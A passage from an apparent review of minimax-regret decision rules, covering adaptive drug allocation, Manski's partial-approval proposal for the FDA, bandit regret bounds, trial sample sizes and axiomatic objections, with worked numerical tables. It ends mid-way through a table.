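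### One group after another

Let $\alpha$ be the average welfare under the old treatment, which the policy maker knows from experience. When group $n$ arrives, the average under the new treatment could be anything from $L_n$ to $U_n$. If $\alpha$ lies between these bounds, the share of the group that gets the new treatment is

$$\delta_n=\frac{U_n-\alpha}{U_n-L_n}.$$

This is the earlier formula for a single group, using the current bounds. The policy maker gives the new treatment to that share of patients, chosen at random, and records what happens to them. The results give new bounds, which determine how to divide the next group. Everyone gets the new treatment once $L_n$ rises above $\alpha$, and nobody gets it if $U_n$ falls below $\alpha$.

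Manski considers a life-threatening disease and measures welfare as the number of years a patient lives in the five years after treatment. Of the patients who take the old drug, 20% die in the first year and another 5% in each later year, so they live 3.5 years on average. The new drug's figures are 10% and 2%, for an average of 4.3 years. As far as anyone knows at the start, though, the new drug's average could be anything from 0 to 5 years, so the policy maker gives it to $1.5/5=30\%$ of the first group.

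A year later, 90% of the patients who took the new drug are alive. If they all died immediately afterwards, the average would be 0.9 years, and if they all lived the full five years, it would be 4.5. The second group's share is therefore $1.0/3.6$, or about 28%. After another year, 88% of the first group are alive, and the bounds become $0.9+0.88=1.78$ and $0.9+4\times0.88=4.42$.

| Year | Possible average on the new drug | Share who get it | Maximum regret | Average years lived by the group |
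|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 | 30% | 1.05 | 3.74 |
| 1 | 0.90 to 4.50 | 28% | 0.72 | 3.72 |
| 2 | 1.78 to 4.42 | 35% | 0.60 | 3.78 |
| 3 | 2.64 to 4.36 | 50% | 0.43 | 3.90 |
| 4 | 3.48 to 4.32 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.28 |
| 5 | 4.30 | 100% | 0 | 4.30 |

The share falls in year 1, even though the new drug has just halved first-year deaths. The largest possible gain from the new drug has dropped by a third, from 1.5 years to 1.0, while the largest possible loss has dropped by only about a quarter, from 3.5 to 2.6. Most doctors would take the low death rate as a good sign for later years and want to use more of the drug. The bounds assume no connection between early and late survival, so the formula can't use that sign.

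Stronger assumptions give narrower bounds, but learning can still be slow. In Manski's second example, a treatment for a chronic disease costs $5,000 and affects patients' health over 20 years. He assumes that in each year it is never worse than no treatment and adds at most a tenth of a healthy year. If a healthy year is worth $10,000, the treatment turns out to cost $2,100 more per patient than its benefits are worth. But the share of patients who get it starts at 65%, peaks at 74% in year 12 after two good years, and reaches zero only in year 18. If a healthy year is worth $20,000, the benefits exceed the cost by $800 per patient, and everyone gets the treatment from year 12.

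### Learning as a by-product

Under Manski's rule, some of the first group get the new treatment whenever it might be better than the old one. If it can't be better, there is nothing useful to learn. Under maximin, nobody gets the new treatment as long as it might be worse, so the hospital never finds out whether it is better. A hospital that maximised expected welfare for each group separately would also give the new treatment to nobody if it expected slightly worse results, and would then never see evidence that could change its mind. In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, Manski warns of a similar problem when institutions favour the status quo over new proposals.

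But Manski's rule doesn't account for the value of learning. Each share depends only on the current bounds, and would be the same if no more patients were going to arrive. Manski sees some merit in this, because no group has to accept worse treatment for the sake of later ones. He also warns that the rule may not minimise the maximum total regret across all groups, and he leaves open which rule would.

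His first example shows why total regret matters. Suppose everyone who takes the new drug dies within a year. The first group's regret is $0.3\times3.5=1.05$, and no later group gets the drug. Now suppose everyone who takes it lives the full five years. The first group's regret is again 1.05, because 70% of patients miss an extra 1.5 years. But after three years of perfect survival, the planner knows only that the average is at least 3 years, so some patients in each of the next three groups still get the old drug. Regret over the four groups adds up to about 3.1. The total is higher in this case because long survival takes years to confirm, whereas the deaths would be known within a year. A planner who cared about the total would probably use more of the new drug while waiting for results.

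In a large population, treating the present group well rarely conflicts with learning for later groups. If 100,000 patients arrive each year, the hospital could estimate the drug's first-year death rate almost as precisely by giving it to 1% of them as by giving it to 30%. Most of the 30% get the drug because it might be better for them, rather than for what the hospital would learn.

In a small clinic the two aims can conflict. Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients, the new one cures between 12% and 52%, and 50 patients arrive each year. The minimax-regret rule gives the new treatment to 5% of them, which is two or three people. A clinic that expected to treat thousands more patients might want to try it on more people.

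### Partial approval of drugs

Manski developed the rule with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind. After two smaller rounds of testing, a drug company usually runs a Phase 3 trial, in which several hundred to several thousand volunteers take part for about three years. The FDA then approves or rejects the drug. Reports of side effects may eventually reveal that the FDA approved a bad drug, but it may never find out that it rejected a good one, because people stop using a drug after it is rejected.

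Three years is often too short to observe the outcomes that matter. Trials of heart drugs may measure cholesterol and blood pressure, for example, instead of heart attacks and length of life. Longer trials would help, but companies and patients don't want to wait.

His compromise is to let companies sell a limited amount of a new drug during a longer Phase 3 trial. The FDA would issue temporary sales licences, perhaps renewed each year as results came in. Expert advisers would set the bounds on the drug's effects, and the minimax-regret formula would determine the limit on sales. At the end of the trial, the FDA would either lift the limit or ban further sales, and it could still withdraw the drug later.

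| | Standard Phase 3 trial | Ordinary approval | Manski's full rule | Temporary sales licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the new drug | Some of the volunteers, chosen at random | Only trial volunteers before approval, any patient afterwards | A random share of all patients | Some trial volunteers, plus other patients up to the sales limit |
| For how long | About three years | No fixed limit once approved | Until the results show which treatment is better | Until the longer trial ends and the FDA decides |
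| Outcomes observed | Often substitutes, such as blood pressure | Trial results, then reported side effects | The outcomes that matter, as they occur | The outcomes that matter among volunteers, plus less reliable data from other patients |
| How results affect use | A statistical test of whether the drug works better | A single yes-or-no decision | New bounds change the share for each group | New bounds change the sales limit, followed by a yes-or-no decision |

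Under the licences, access to the limited supply of drugs outside the trial would depend on doctors, insurers and prices rather than random assignment, so differences between buyers and other patients could distort the comparison. Manski accepts this because Americans value being able to choose their treatment. A centralised system such as England's National Health Service could follow the full rule more closely.

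The first example allows a rough comparison of the adaptive rule with ordinary approval. Suppose the regulator approves the new drug after a three-year trial because 86% of patients on it would be alive, compared with 70% on the old one. By then, three yearly groups have missed an average of 0.8 years each, or 2.4 in total. Under the adaptive rule, the total shortfall is about 2.1.

The new drug could instead have a hidden defect that kills all the remaining patients in the fourth year. Their average survival would then be 2.64 years, and the total loss under the adaptive rule would be about 1.2 years over four groups before it stopped. If the regulator kept following the trial patients after approving the drug, it would discover the defect a year later, with a loss of 0.86. If it stopped following them, the defect would appear only when the first ordinary patients reached their fourth year.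 By then four whole groups would have taken the drug, for a total loss of about 3.4. Much of the benefit of Manski's proposal therefore comes from following patients for longer, which a regulator could do without dividing patients.

When Manski returned to *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* in 2009, he suggested that longer studies could limit problems like those caused by Vioxx, a painkiller whose maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The blog Healthcare Economist objected that it is hard to justify limiting sales of a beneficial drug, or selling a harmful one at all. This assumes that somebody already knows whether the drug is beneficial or harmful. The blog's practical objections are stronger: longer trials would make drug development more expensive, and insurers might refuse to cover a drug until it had full approval. Manski also leaves open how his proposal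 would affect companies' willingness to develop new drugs.

A regulator can have reason to grant partial approval without using minimax regret. *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals*, by Xu, Lopomo and colleagues, studies a regulator who cares about a drug's expected effectiveness but doesn't know the company's cost of further testing. The paper finds that the best policy may include partially approving drugs with low expected effectiveness, on condition that they are tested further.

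### Plans that experiment on purpose

Researchers study deliberate learning through a problem called the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines. As Slivkins (2019) explains in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, a decision maker chooses one option in each of $T$ rounds and sees only the result of that option. If $\mu(a)$ is the average payoff of option $a$ and $\mu^*$ is the highest average available, the total regret is

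$$R(T)=\mu^*T-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the option chosen in round $t$.

Suppose a hospital treats $T$ patients and sees each result before treating the next patient. The old treatment cures 50%, and the new one could cure anywhere from 30% to 90%. Under maximin, the hospital always uses the old treatment, which guarantees an expected $T/2$ cures. Adusumilli (2021), in *Risk and Optimal Policies in Bandit Experiments*, calls the maximin plan in this kind of problem "trivial and excessively pessimistic". If the new treatment cures 90%, the hospital's regret reaches its maximum of $0.4T$, or 400,000 expected cures for a million patients.

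Applying Manski's rule literally after each patient wouldn't solve the problem. As with the hospital's trial, individual results would never change the bounds, so the new treatment's share would stay at two thirds and maximum regret would grow by 0.133 per patient. Manski avoids this by assuming each group is so large that sampling error disappears.

A simple plan that does learn is to run a trial of fixed length and then use whichever treatment did better. If $N$ patients try the new treatment, the trial itself may cost a number of cures proportional to $N$. The estimated cure rate will also have an error of about $1/\sqrt N$, so the hospital may give up to $T$ later patients a treatment that is worse by about that much. Ignoring constants, the worst total is roughly

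$$N+\frac{T}{\sqrt N}.$$

This is smallest when $N$ is about $T^{2/3}$, which makes the total regret about $T^{2/3}$ too. Slivkins proves an upper limit of this order, apart from a factor that grows with the logarithm of $T$. For a million patients, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000.

A fixed trial is wasteful because its length can't depend on the results. Suppose the hospital plans a 1,000-patient trial for a population of 10,000. If the new treatment cures only 30%, the hospital loses 200 cures during the trial. If it could stop early, it might notice the problem within 100 patients and lose only about 20. If the cure rate is 49% or 51%, the trial is too short, and the hospital makes the wrong choice about a quarter of the time.

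The hospital can do better by using the new treatment until its results are clearly worse than the old treatment's 50%, then switching back permanently. Suppose the cure rates differ by $\Delta$. Detecting the difference takes roughly $1/\Delta^2$ patients, and each patient who gets the worse treatment is $\Delta$ less likely to be cured, so the hospital loses about $1/\Delta$ cures. If the difference is too small to detect among $T$ patients, it loses at most $\Delta T$ cures. For 10,000 patients, the loss is greatest when the cure rates differ by about one percentage point, and is then roughly 100 cures.

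| Difference in cure rates | Patients needed to detect it | Cures lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 100 | 10 |
| 1 percentage point | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 1,000,000 | 10 |

Regret is greatest when the difference is about $1/\sqrt T$, because smaller differences matter less and larger ones are easier to detect. Both losses are then about $\sqrt T$, so a good plan keeps its maximum regret to the order of $\sqrt T$, or about 1,000 cures for a million patients. That is about one per thousand patients, and this average falls as $T$ grows. Under maximin, the worst-case regret stays at 0.4 cures per patient.

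No plan can improve on this order. The usual proof, which *Experimentation and Commitment under Reward Shifts* (2026) also uses, takes any plan and constructs two cases that the plan can't both handle well. For the hospital, the new treatment might cure slightly more than 50% of patients in one case and slightly less in the other. A plan that drops the new treatment soon after poor results will sometimes drop it when it is better, and a plan that persists will give it to many patients when it is worse. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reproduces a theorem that every plan for choosing among $A$ options has a maximum regret of at least $\sqrt{AT}/24$, which is about 59 for two options and a million rounds.

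The gap between 59 and 1,000 shows that the order of growth may be a poor guide to actual losses. Opocher calls a design rate-optimal if its worst regret shrinks as fast as possible when the sample grows, but the worst regrets of two such designs can still differ by a large constant factor. Adusumilli therefore calculates the best plans numerically, including the minimax-regret plan, which he finds from its least favourable prior.

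With one known option and one unknown, the optimal plan for a given prior is to try the unknown option first and never return to it after stopping. A pause would bring no new information, so if the option is worth trying again later, it is worth trying now, while there is more time to benefit from it. The results needed to justify continuing also get better over time, because fewer rounds remain in which to use new information. Manski's shares do not depend on how many patients are still to come.

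Adusumilli compares optimal plans with Thompson sampling, a popular method that chooses each option with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the best. Thompson sampling's regret, averaged over a prior, is often twice that of the optimal plan.

A person who assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes can also experiment on purpose. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) derives an exact rule for one version of the problem with a known option and an unknown one. Under this rule, the person always tries the unknown option if its expected advantage, divided by the standard deviation of their beliefs about it, is above −0.276. For example, if the standard deviation is 1, they try an unknown option that they expect to be worse by 0.2, which someone who cared only about the next round would not do.

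Caution about payoffs can discourage experiments without preventing them. *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (2021) considers someone who dislikes ambiguity and expects unfavourable results from an unknown option. This caution has the same effect as subtracting a fixed amount from the option's payoff, whatever the person currently believes about it. They still experiment if the expected benefit of continuing exceeds that amount plus the income they give up from the safe option.

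Sometimes the experiment matters only for a later decision about a whole population. *How to Sample and When to Stop Sampling* (Adusumilli, 2025) also shows how to divide the sample in the costly comparison of two treatments described earlier. Under minimax regret, the researcher divides it in proportion to how variable each treatment's results are. The results that arrive don't change this division, only when the experiment stops. In the bandit problem, by contrast, patients' own results count towards the total, so the plan stops using a treatment that is doing badly.

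Bandit plans suit choices whose results are quick and complete, such as which article a news website should show to its next visitor. They are harder to use when survival takes five years to observe or when many outcomes go unrecorded. Manski's rule allows for both difficulties but assumes that sampling error is negligible. In 2007, Manski called the problem of handling incomplete evidence and sampling error together over several periods "entirely an open question".

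## How large a study does each rule justify?

A hospital that runs one trial and then settles on a treatment has a simpler problem than one that learns from every new group of patients, because it only has to decide how many patients to recruit. Researchers conventionally recruit enough patients to give the trial a good chance of detecting an improvement of some particular size. Manski and the economist Aleksey Tetenov would instead recruit enough to bring maximum regret down to an acceptable level.

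Regret is still the probability of choosing the worse treatment multiplied by the welfare lost by choosing it. It is highest when the difference between treatments is moderate, because a trial seldom leads to the wrong choice when the difference is large, and the wrong choice loses little welfare when the difference is tiny.

### A trial with two patients

Suppose a hospital knows nothing about two treatments, A and B, so each might cure anywhere from 0% to 100% of patients. Without data, splitting patients evenly between them gives a maximum regret of 0.5. The hospital then tries each treatment on one patient. If only one of them recovers, it gives that patient's treatment to all later patients. If both recover or neither does, it splits later patients evenly. The table shows what happens if A cures 25% of patients and B cures 75%.

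| Result | Probability | Later patients who get A | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B's patient recovers | 0.5625 | None | 0 |
| Both recover, or neither | 0.375 | Half | 0.25 |
| Only A's patient recovers | 0.0625 | All | 0.5 |

If the cure rates differ by $\Delta$, the average share of later patients who get the worse treatment is $(1-\Delta)/2$, so average regret is $\Delta(1-\Delta)/2$. This is highest, at 0.125, when $\Delta$ is one half, as in the table. Testing two patients therefore lowers maximum regret from 0.5 to 0.125, three quarters of the reduction a perfect test would achieve.

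The average regret seems low for such a small trial, but it masks a one-in-sixteen chance that everyone gets the worse treatment. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, prefer squared regret for this reason. That mistake accounts for a quarter of the average regret here, but 40% of the average squared regret.

### Larger trials

Manski and Tetenov did the same calculation for larger trials in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules* (2015, published 2016). They call a plan ε-optimal if its maximum regret is no more than ε. The table gives the number of patients needed for each treatment when each patient either recovers or doesn't and the cure rates could be anything.

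| Maximum regret allowed | Choose the treatment with more recoveries | Choose by a 5% test | Choose by a 1% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 145 | 3,488 | 7,963 |
| 0.03 | 17 | 382 | 879 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 138 | 310 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 33 | 79 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 16 | 35 |

If the hospital chooses the treatment with more recoveries in a study of $n$ patients per treatment, its maximum regret is about $0.12/\sqrt n$, so halving that regret takes four times as many patients. With 145 patients per treatment, regret is greatest when the recovery rates differ by about 4.4 percentage points, and the hospital then chooses the worse treatment about 23% of the time.

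The last two columns apply to a hospital that keeps the old treatment unless the new one passes a statistical test. Under a 5% test, a new treatment that is no better than the old one has at most a 5% chance of passing. Trial designers then usually recruit enough patients to give a treatment that is better by some chosen amount an 80% or 90% chance of passing. They call this chance the trial's power.

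A trial designed to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points with 80% power needs 309 patients per treatment. If the improvement really is 10 points, the test has a 20% chance of missing it, so regret is $0.2\times0.1=0.02$. But Manski and Tetenov find a maximum regret of 0.034, because the test misses an improvement of about 6 points more than half the time. If the hospital instead chose the treatment with more recoveries in the same data, its maximum regret would be about 0.007.

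Tetenov (2017), in *Choosing sample size in randomized experiments*, reports that a 5% test generally has about five times the maximum regret of a simple comparison of recoveries, so it needs about 25 times as many patients for the same guarantee. The test does worse because it puts the burden of proof on the new treatment. When that treatment is only slightly better, the test fails to choose it nearly 95% of the time, while the simple comparison is wrong about half the time.

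*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* gives the example of a trial in early 2020, in which doctors in China gave lopinavir and ritonavir to patients with severe COVID-19. Within 28 days, 19 of the 99 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 25 of the 100 on standard care alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers reported no benefit. Someone who only compared death rates would have used the drugs. Britain's much larger RECOVERY trial later found that they did not reduce deaths, so using them would have saved nobody, but the regret in terms of survival would have been close to zero for the same reason.

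Manski and Tetenov also reconsidered a real trial in *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* (2019). The trial, MSLT-II, enrolled melanoma patients with cancer in a lymph node and compared removing the nearby nodes with watching them by ultrasound. Its designers recruited 1,939 patients to have an 83% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in three-year survival, which left a 17% chance of missing it. Manski and Tetenov multiply 0.17 by 0.05 to get an acceptable regret of 0.0085. They also count chronic swelling, a side effect of the surgery, as a loss of one fifth of the value of surviving. By this standard, 488 patients would have been enough. Their standard is stricter in one way, because it limits regret to 0.0085 for every possible difference, not just 5 points.

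### What the critics answer

Many medical statisticians want larger trials. *Clinical trial size* (Haybittle, 1988) reports on a meeting of cancer statisticians who wanted trials of more than 1,000 patients, because even small improvements in survival are worth having. Manski and Tetenov can accommodate this by choosing a smaller ε. Limiting maximum regret to one cure per thousand patients would take about 14,500 patients per treatment.

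The choice of ε therefore matters a great deal, and one way to make it less arbitrary is to include the cost of the trial. Suppose $N$ future patients will get the chosen treatment, a cure is worth $V$, and each participant costs $k$. Total maximum regret, including the cost, is about

$$\frac{0.12}{\sqrt n}\,NV+2kn,$$

which is smallest when $n$ is about $(0.03\,NV/k)^{2/3}$. If a cure is worth $20,000 and each participant costs $10,000, a hospital should recruit about 70 patients per treatment when 10,000 future patients will benefit, and about 1,500 when a million will. Minimax regret can thus justify the large trials that the cancer statisticians wanted, but only for common diseases.

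In *Current sample size conventions*, Bacchetti (2010) argues that a study isn't inadequate just because its power is below 80%. The formula for maximum regret supports this argument because each extra patient is worth a little less than the one before, with no threshold. *Smaller clinical trials for decision making* describes a trial whose result would often have lost statistical significance with fewer patients, although the economic case for adopting the treatment would hardly have changed.

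Small trials can still mislead people who read them carelessly, as Diana Elbourne warns in *In the Era of Systematic Reviews, Does the Size of an Individual Trial Still Matter?* Her opponents in the same article expect more and smaller trials to produce evidence faster. Maximum regret includes the risk of choosing the wrong treatment, but not the harm done if other doctors take a lucky result as proof and nobody runs another trial.

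Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, gives a stronger defence of conventional tests: drug companies know more about their drugs than the regulator does, and a strict test discourages them from proposing bad ones. Suppose a trial costs $30 million and approval is worth $200 million to the company. If a useless drug has a 15% chance of passing, the company's expected gain from approval is $30 million, which just covers the trial. A stricter test would make the attempt unprofitable. Tetenov estimates that the right significance level for an average Phase III trial is about 15%, which is less strict than the usual 5%.

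Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2026), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, extend this kind of reasoning to trials that test several hypotheses. If extra hypotheses cost nothing to test, the regulator should apply a stricter standard to each one. If costs rise in proportion to the number of hypotheses, no correction is needed. Manski and Tetenov accept that incentives may change the answer for drug approval and limit their argument to trials that help doctors choose between treatments already in use.

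### Which treatment to choose after the trial

When equal numbers of patients get each treatment, the exact minimax-regret rule is to choose the treatment with more recoveries and divide later patients equally after a tie. The rule changes if a coin toss decides each participant's treatment, because the two groups then usually differ in size. As Opocher explains, Stoye proved that the hospital should then choose the treatment with the higher value of

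$$N\left(\bar y-\tfrac12\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of patients who got it and $\bar y$ is the share who recovered. This works like a vote. Each recovery is a vote for that patient's treatment, and each failure is a vote for the other one.

Suppose 36 of 60 patients recover on the old treatment and 25 of 40 on the new one. The new treatment has the higher recovery rate, 62.5% against 60%. But the old treatment wins the vote by 51 to 49, because its 36 recoveries and the new treatment's 15 failures all count as votes for it. The rule guards against states in which one cure rate is as far above 50% as the other is below it, where a failure on one treatment is as informative as a recovery on the other. A doctor who sees that both treatments cure about 60% of patients has little reason to worry about such states and would probably do better to compare the rates.

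Keisuke Hirano and Jack Porter showed in 2009 that, in large trials, choosing the treatment with the better estimated result is approximately optimal under minimax regret. *Minimax-regret treatment rules with many treatments* extends their result to more than two treatments, but finds that the rule can do badly in small samples if some treatments have far more participants than others.

In *ELEVEN*, Schlag (2006) finds that 11 tests are enough to limit maximum regret to 0.05 when comparing two treatments, even if outcomes can take any value between 0 and 1. Manski and Tetenov's figure of six patients per treatment gives a total of 12. The twelfth patient doesn't improve the decision, because one more result can turn a six-to-five majority into a tie but can't reverse it.

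### What a maximin hospital would pay

A maximin hospital would again pay nothing for any of these trials, whatever their size, because both treatments might cure nobody. The melanoma trial is also worthless to it, because there might be no survivors under either option.

The hospital would pay for a trial if it could rule out cases like these, in which both treatments do badly. Suppose it knew that one treatment cured 25% of patients and the other 75%, but not which was which. The two-patient trial would then raise the guaranteed average cure rate from 50% to 62.5% and lower maximum regret by 12.5 percentage points, so it would have the same value under both rules.

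### More data or better data

So far, the trials have recorded every outcome that matters. When some outcomes are missing, researchers can spend their money either on more participants or on finding the missing outcomes. Dominitz and Manski (2017), in *More Data or Better Data?*, compare a cheap survey that some people don't answer with an expensive one that everyone answers. The aim is to estimate an average between 0 and 1, and regret is the average squared error of the estimate. If a share $r$ of people answer the cheap survey and $N$ is the number of answers, the maximum regrets of two simple estimates are

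$$\frac14\left[\frac{r^2}{N}+(1-r)^2\right]\ \text{for the cheap survey},\qquad \frac1{4N}\ \text{for the expensive one}.$$

The term $(1-r)^2$ does not shrink as $N$ grows, so if 80% of people answer, the cheap survey's maximum regret stays above 0.01 however large the sample. The expensive survey's maximum regret falls to 0.01 with 25 people.

If each answer costs $20 in the cheap survey and $200 in the expensive one, the expensive survey has the lower maximum regret for any budget above $4,680. That amount buys about 23 expensive answers or 234 cheap ones. With $20,000, the maximum regret is 0.0025 for the expensive survey and 0.0102 for the cheap one.

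Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey reached a similar conclusion in their 1954 review of Alfred Kinsey's research on sexual behaviour. They advised spending much more to interview someone who had refused than to interview a new person. A new interview reduces only sampling error, while an interview with a refuser also reduces the possible bias.

These figures allow for the possibility that everyone who doesn't answer has the same extreme outcome. Researchers who could rule that out would get more from the cheap survey. A maximin decision maker would pay for neither survey and estimate one half, as with the coin of unknown bias.

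Imprecise measurement has a similar effect. If a cheap method shows only which quarter of the possible range contains a patient's best drug dose, Dominitz and Manski's formula implies that unlimited data from this method are no better than 16 exact measurements.

In a choice between treatments, extra participants can stop reducing maximum regret, as they did for the government that relied on foreign data. Tetenov (2009), in *Measuring Precision of Statistical Inference on Partially Identified Parameters*, finds the same threshold for an experiment that measures only part of a treatment's effect. Extra participants stop helping once the standard error falls to about 0.8 times the largest possible unmeasured effect. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, studies trials with missing outcomes, where Tetenov notes that extra participants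 also stop reducing maximum regret.

For example, a trial might measure cures accurately but miss later effects that could raise or lower the difference between treatments by 5 percentage points. If about half the patients in each group recover, the approximate maximum regrets are as follows.

| Patients per treatment | No later effects | Unknown later effects |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
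| 150 | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| 314 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.025 |

Beyond about 314 patients per treatment, recruiting more does not reduce maximum regret if the later effects remain unknown. A researcher who looked only at the width of a confidence interval might keep recruiting, because the interval would still be narrowing. Following the existing patients for longer would be more useful. If this reduced the uncertainty about later effects to 2.5 percentage points in either direction, maximum regret would fall from 0.025 to about 0.014.

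## What are the main objections to choosing by regret?

Minimax regret compares each action with the best one available in every state, and most objections to the rule concern that comparison. (Two others came up earlier: the rule can give useful evidence no value, and it can treat similar people differently.)

### Options that nobody takes

Suppose a person who cannot randomize must choose between action $a$, which yields 8 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and action $b$, which yields 2 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. Under minimax regret, they choose $a$. Then they learn of a third action, $c$, which yields 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2.

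| | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret without $c$ | Largest regret with $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action $a$ | 8 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Action $b$ | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Action $c$ | 0 | 10 | – | 8 |

They now choose $b$, because $c$'s payoff of 10 makes the regret from $a$ much larger in state 2. Someone who maximised expected welfare might switch to $c$, but would never switch from $a$ to $b$ because $c$ became available.

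Chernoff objected in 1954 that an option a person rejects should not affect their choice among the rest, a principle called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In this example, the choice also depends on whether the person compares the actions in pairs or all at once. If they compare two at a time, $a$ beats $b$, and $c$ beats both, so they choose $c$. If they compare all three at once, they choose $b$, which loses to each of the others in a pair. Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, takes Chernoff's objection to be about this kind of inconsistency.

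Manski replies that Chernoff only reported his own sense of what is reasonable. For Manski, the principle matters only if breaking it lowers welfare. He points out that when minimax regret recommends a single action, that action is not dominated. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1993 that nobody can judge a decision rule by such axioms without considering the context.

This is a weak defence, because many bad choices are undominated. For example, throwing away a ladder that has passed a 99% reliable test is undominated, since it does slightly better if the ladder is defective. Manski rejects maximin for ignoring evidence in this way, so he can't defend minimax regret just by showing that its choices are undominated.

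Mixing removes the odd result in this example but not the general problem. An equal mix of $a$ and $c$ yields 4 and 5, more than $b$ in both states, so a person who could mix would never use $b$ once $c$ was available. But the problem remains for the hospital, whose old treatment cures 50% of patients and whose new one cures 30% or 90%. With only these two treatments, it gives the new one to two thirds of patients. If a third treatment would cure everyone in the good state and nobody in the bad one, the new treatment's share rises to five sixths, although no patient gets the third treatment.

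The third treatment has some relevance, because the hospital would use it if a test showed that the good state was true. It therefore raises the value of a perfect test from 0.133 to 0.167 under minimax regret, and from 0.10 to 0.15 for a hospital that thinks the two states equally likely. That increase seems right, but it is harder to explain why the third treatment should change what the hospital does without a test.

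Adding an option can even stop someone from buying evidence. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) describes a delivery robot that has fallen downstairs with 1,000 cupcakes and broken either one or ten of them. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or pay 4,999 to check the damage before deciding.

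| | One broken | Ten broken | Largest regret | Largest regret with the new option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Check first | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 14,999 |
| New option | 20,000 | −20,000 | – | 20,000 |

The robot checks at first, but once it has a new option with twice the stakes of continuing, it continues without checking. It changes its choice only because it can't take the new option after a check. If it could, checking would yield 15,001 with one broken cupcake, the largest regret from checking would still be 4,999, and the robot would still check. Anyone using minimax regret to value evidence should therefore list everything they could do after seeing it.

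### The axioms behind each rule

Theorists compare decision rules by listing axioms, which are simple conditions that a reasonable rule might satisfy, and working out which rules satisfy them. The mathematician John Milnor did this for choice without probabilities; his study first appeared as *Games Against Nature* (1951). Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, give a later version, in which maximin and minimax regret share six axioms:

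- Ordering: a person can rank all the actions on a list, without going round in circles.
- Symmetry: the names of the states and actions make no difference.
- Domination: a person prefers an action that does better in every state.
- Continuity: a ranking that holds as payoffs get closer and closer to some values also holds at those values.
- Convexity: someone who is indifferent between two actions likes an even mixture at least as much as either.
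- Column duplication: listing the same state twice makes no difference.

The rules also differ on independence of irrelevant alternatives. Maximin satisfies it in full, but minimax regret satisfies it only when the added option is never the single best one in any state. Adding $c$ could change the choice above because $c$ is the single best option in at least one state.

The other is the independence axiom. Suppose there is some chance that the person will get the same result whatever they choose. Under the axiom, this chance should not change their choice. Minimax regret satisfies the axiom because the chance shrinks every regret in the same proportion. Maximin satisfies only a weaker version, in which that result is also the same in every state.

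For example, suppose each patient has a 50% chance of going to another clinic, which cures everyone in the bad state and nobody in the good state.

| | Bad state | Good state | Lowest welfare | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old treatment | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| New treatment | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

The hospital has no control over the other clinic, but under maximin it now switches from the old treatment to the new one. Under minimax regret it doesn't change its choice, because its regrets are half what they were. Stoye (2011) finds that the independence axiom is what selects minimax regret over maximin.

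Puppe and Schlag prove that, among rules satisfying the six shared axioms, maximin is the only one that satisfies the full irrelevant-alternatives axiom and the weaker independence axiom, while minimax regret is the only one that satisfies the limited irrelevant-alternatives axiom and the full independence axiom. So no rule can satisfy the six shared axioms and the full versions of both the others. Someone who rejects minimax regret because it depends on unchosen options must give up either the full independence axiom or one of the six shared axioms.

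Expected welfare satisfies both in full but violates one of the shared axioms. It breaks symmetry if the states have different probabilities, because their names then matter, and it breaks column duplication if the probabilities are equal, because listing a state twice doubles its weight. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats dependence on unchosen options as the behaviour that reveals ambiguity.

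The axioms don't always single out one rule. Suppose every possible profit in a boom is higher than every possible profit in a recession. Puppe and Schlag show that a firm could then completely ignore the recession, or the boom, and still satisfy all the axioms for either rule. The symmetry axiom imposes no constraint in this case, because no profit is possible in both states.

### Plans that people abandon

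Regret depends on the list of options, which causes problems when the list changes over time. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, use the example of a student with an exam in two days. She can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. The numbers below fit the conditions of their example.

| Plan | Easy exam | Hard exam | Largest regret |
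|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Play both days | 8 | 1 | 9 |

The student plans to play today and study tomorrow. By tomorrow she can no longer study on both days, so the 10 drops out of the comparison. The largest regret is then 4 for studying and 3 for playing, so she plays again, even though she has learned nothing new about the exam.

A decision maker can lose options as evidence arrives. In Hayashi's example, an investor must sell a share by the end of the second period. The price rises by 5 or falls by 7 in the first period. In the second, it rises by 14 or falls by 4 if it rose in the first, and rises by 11 or falls by 9 if it fell.

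| Plan | Up, up | Up, down | Down, up | Down, down | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
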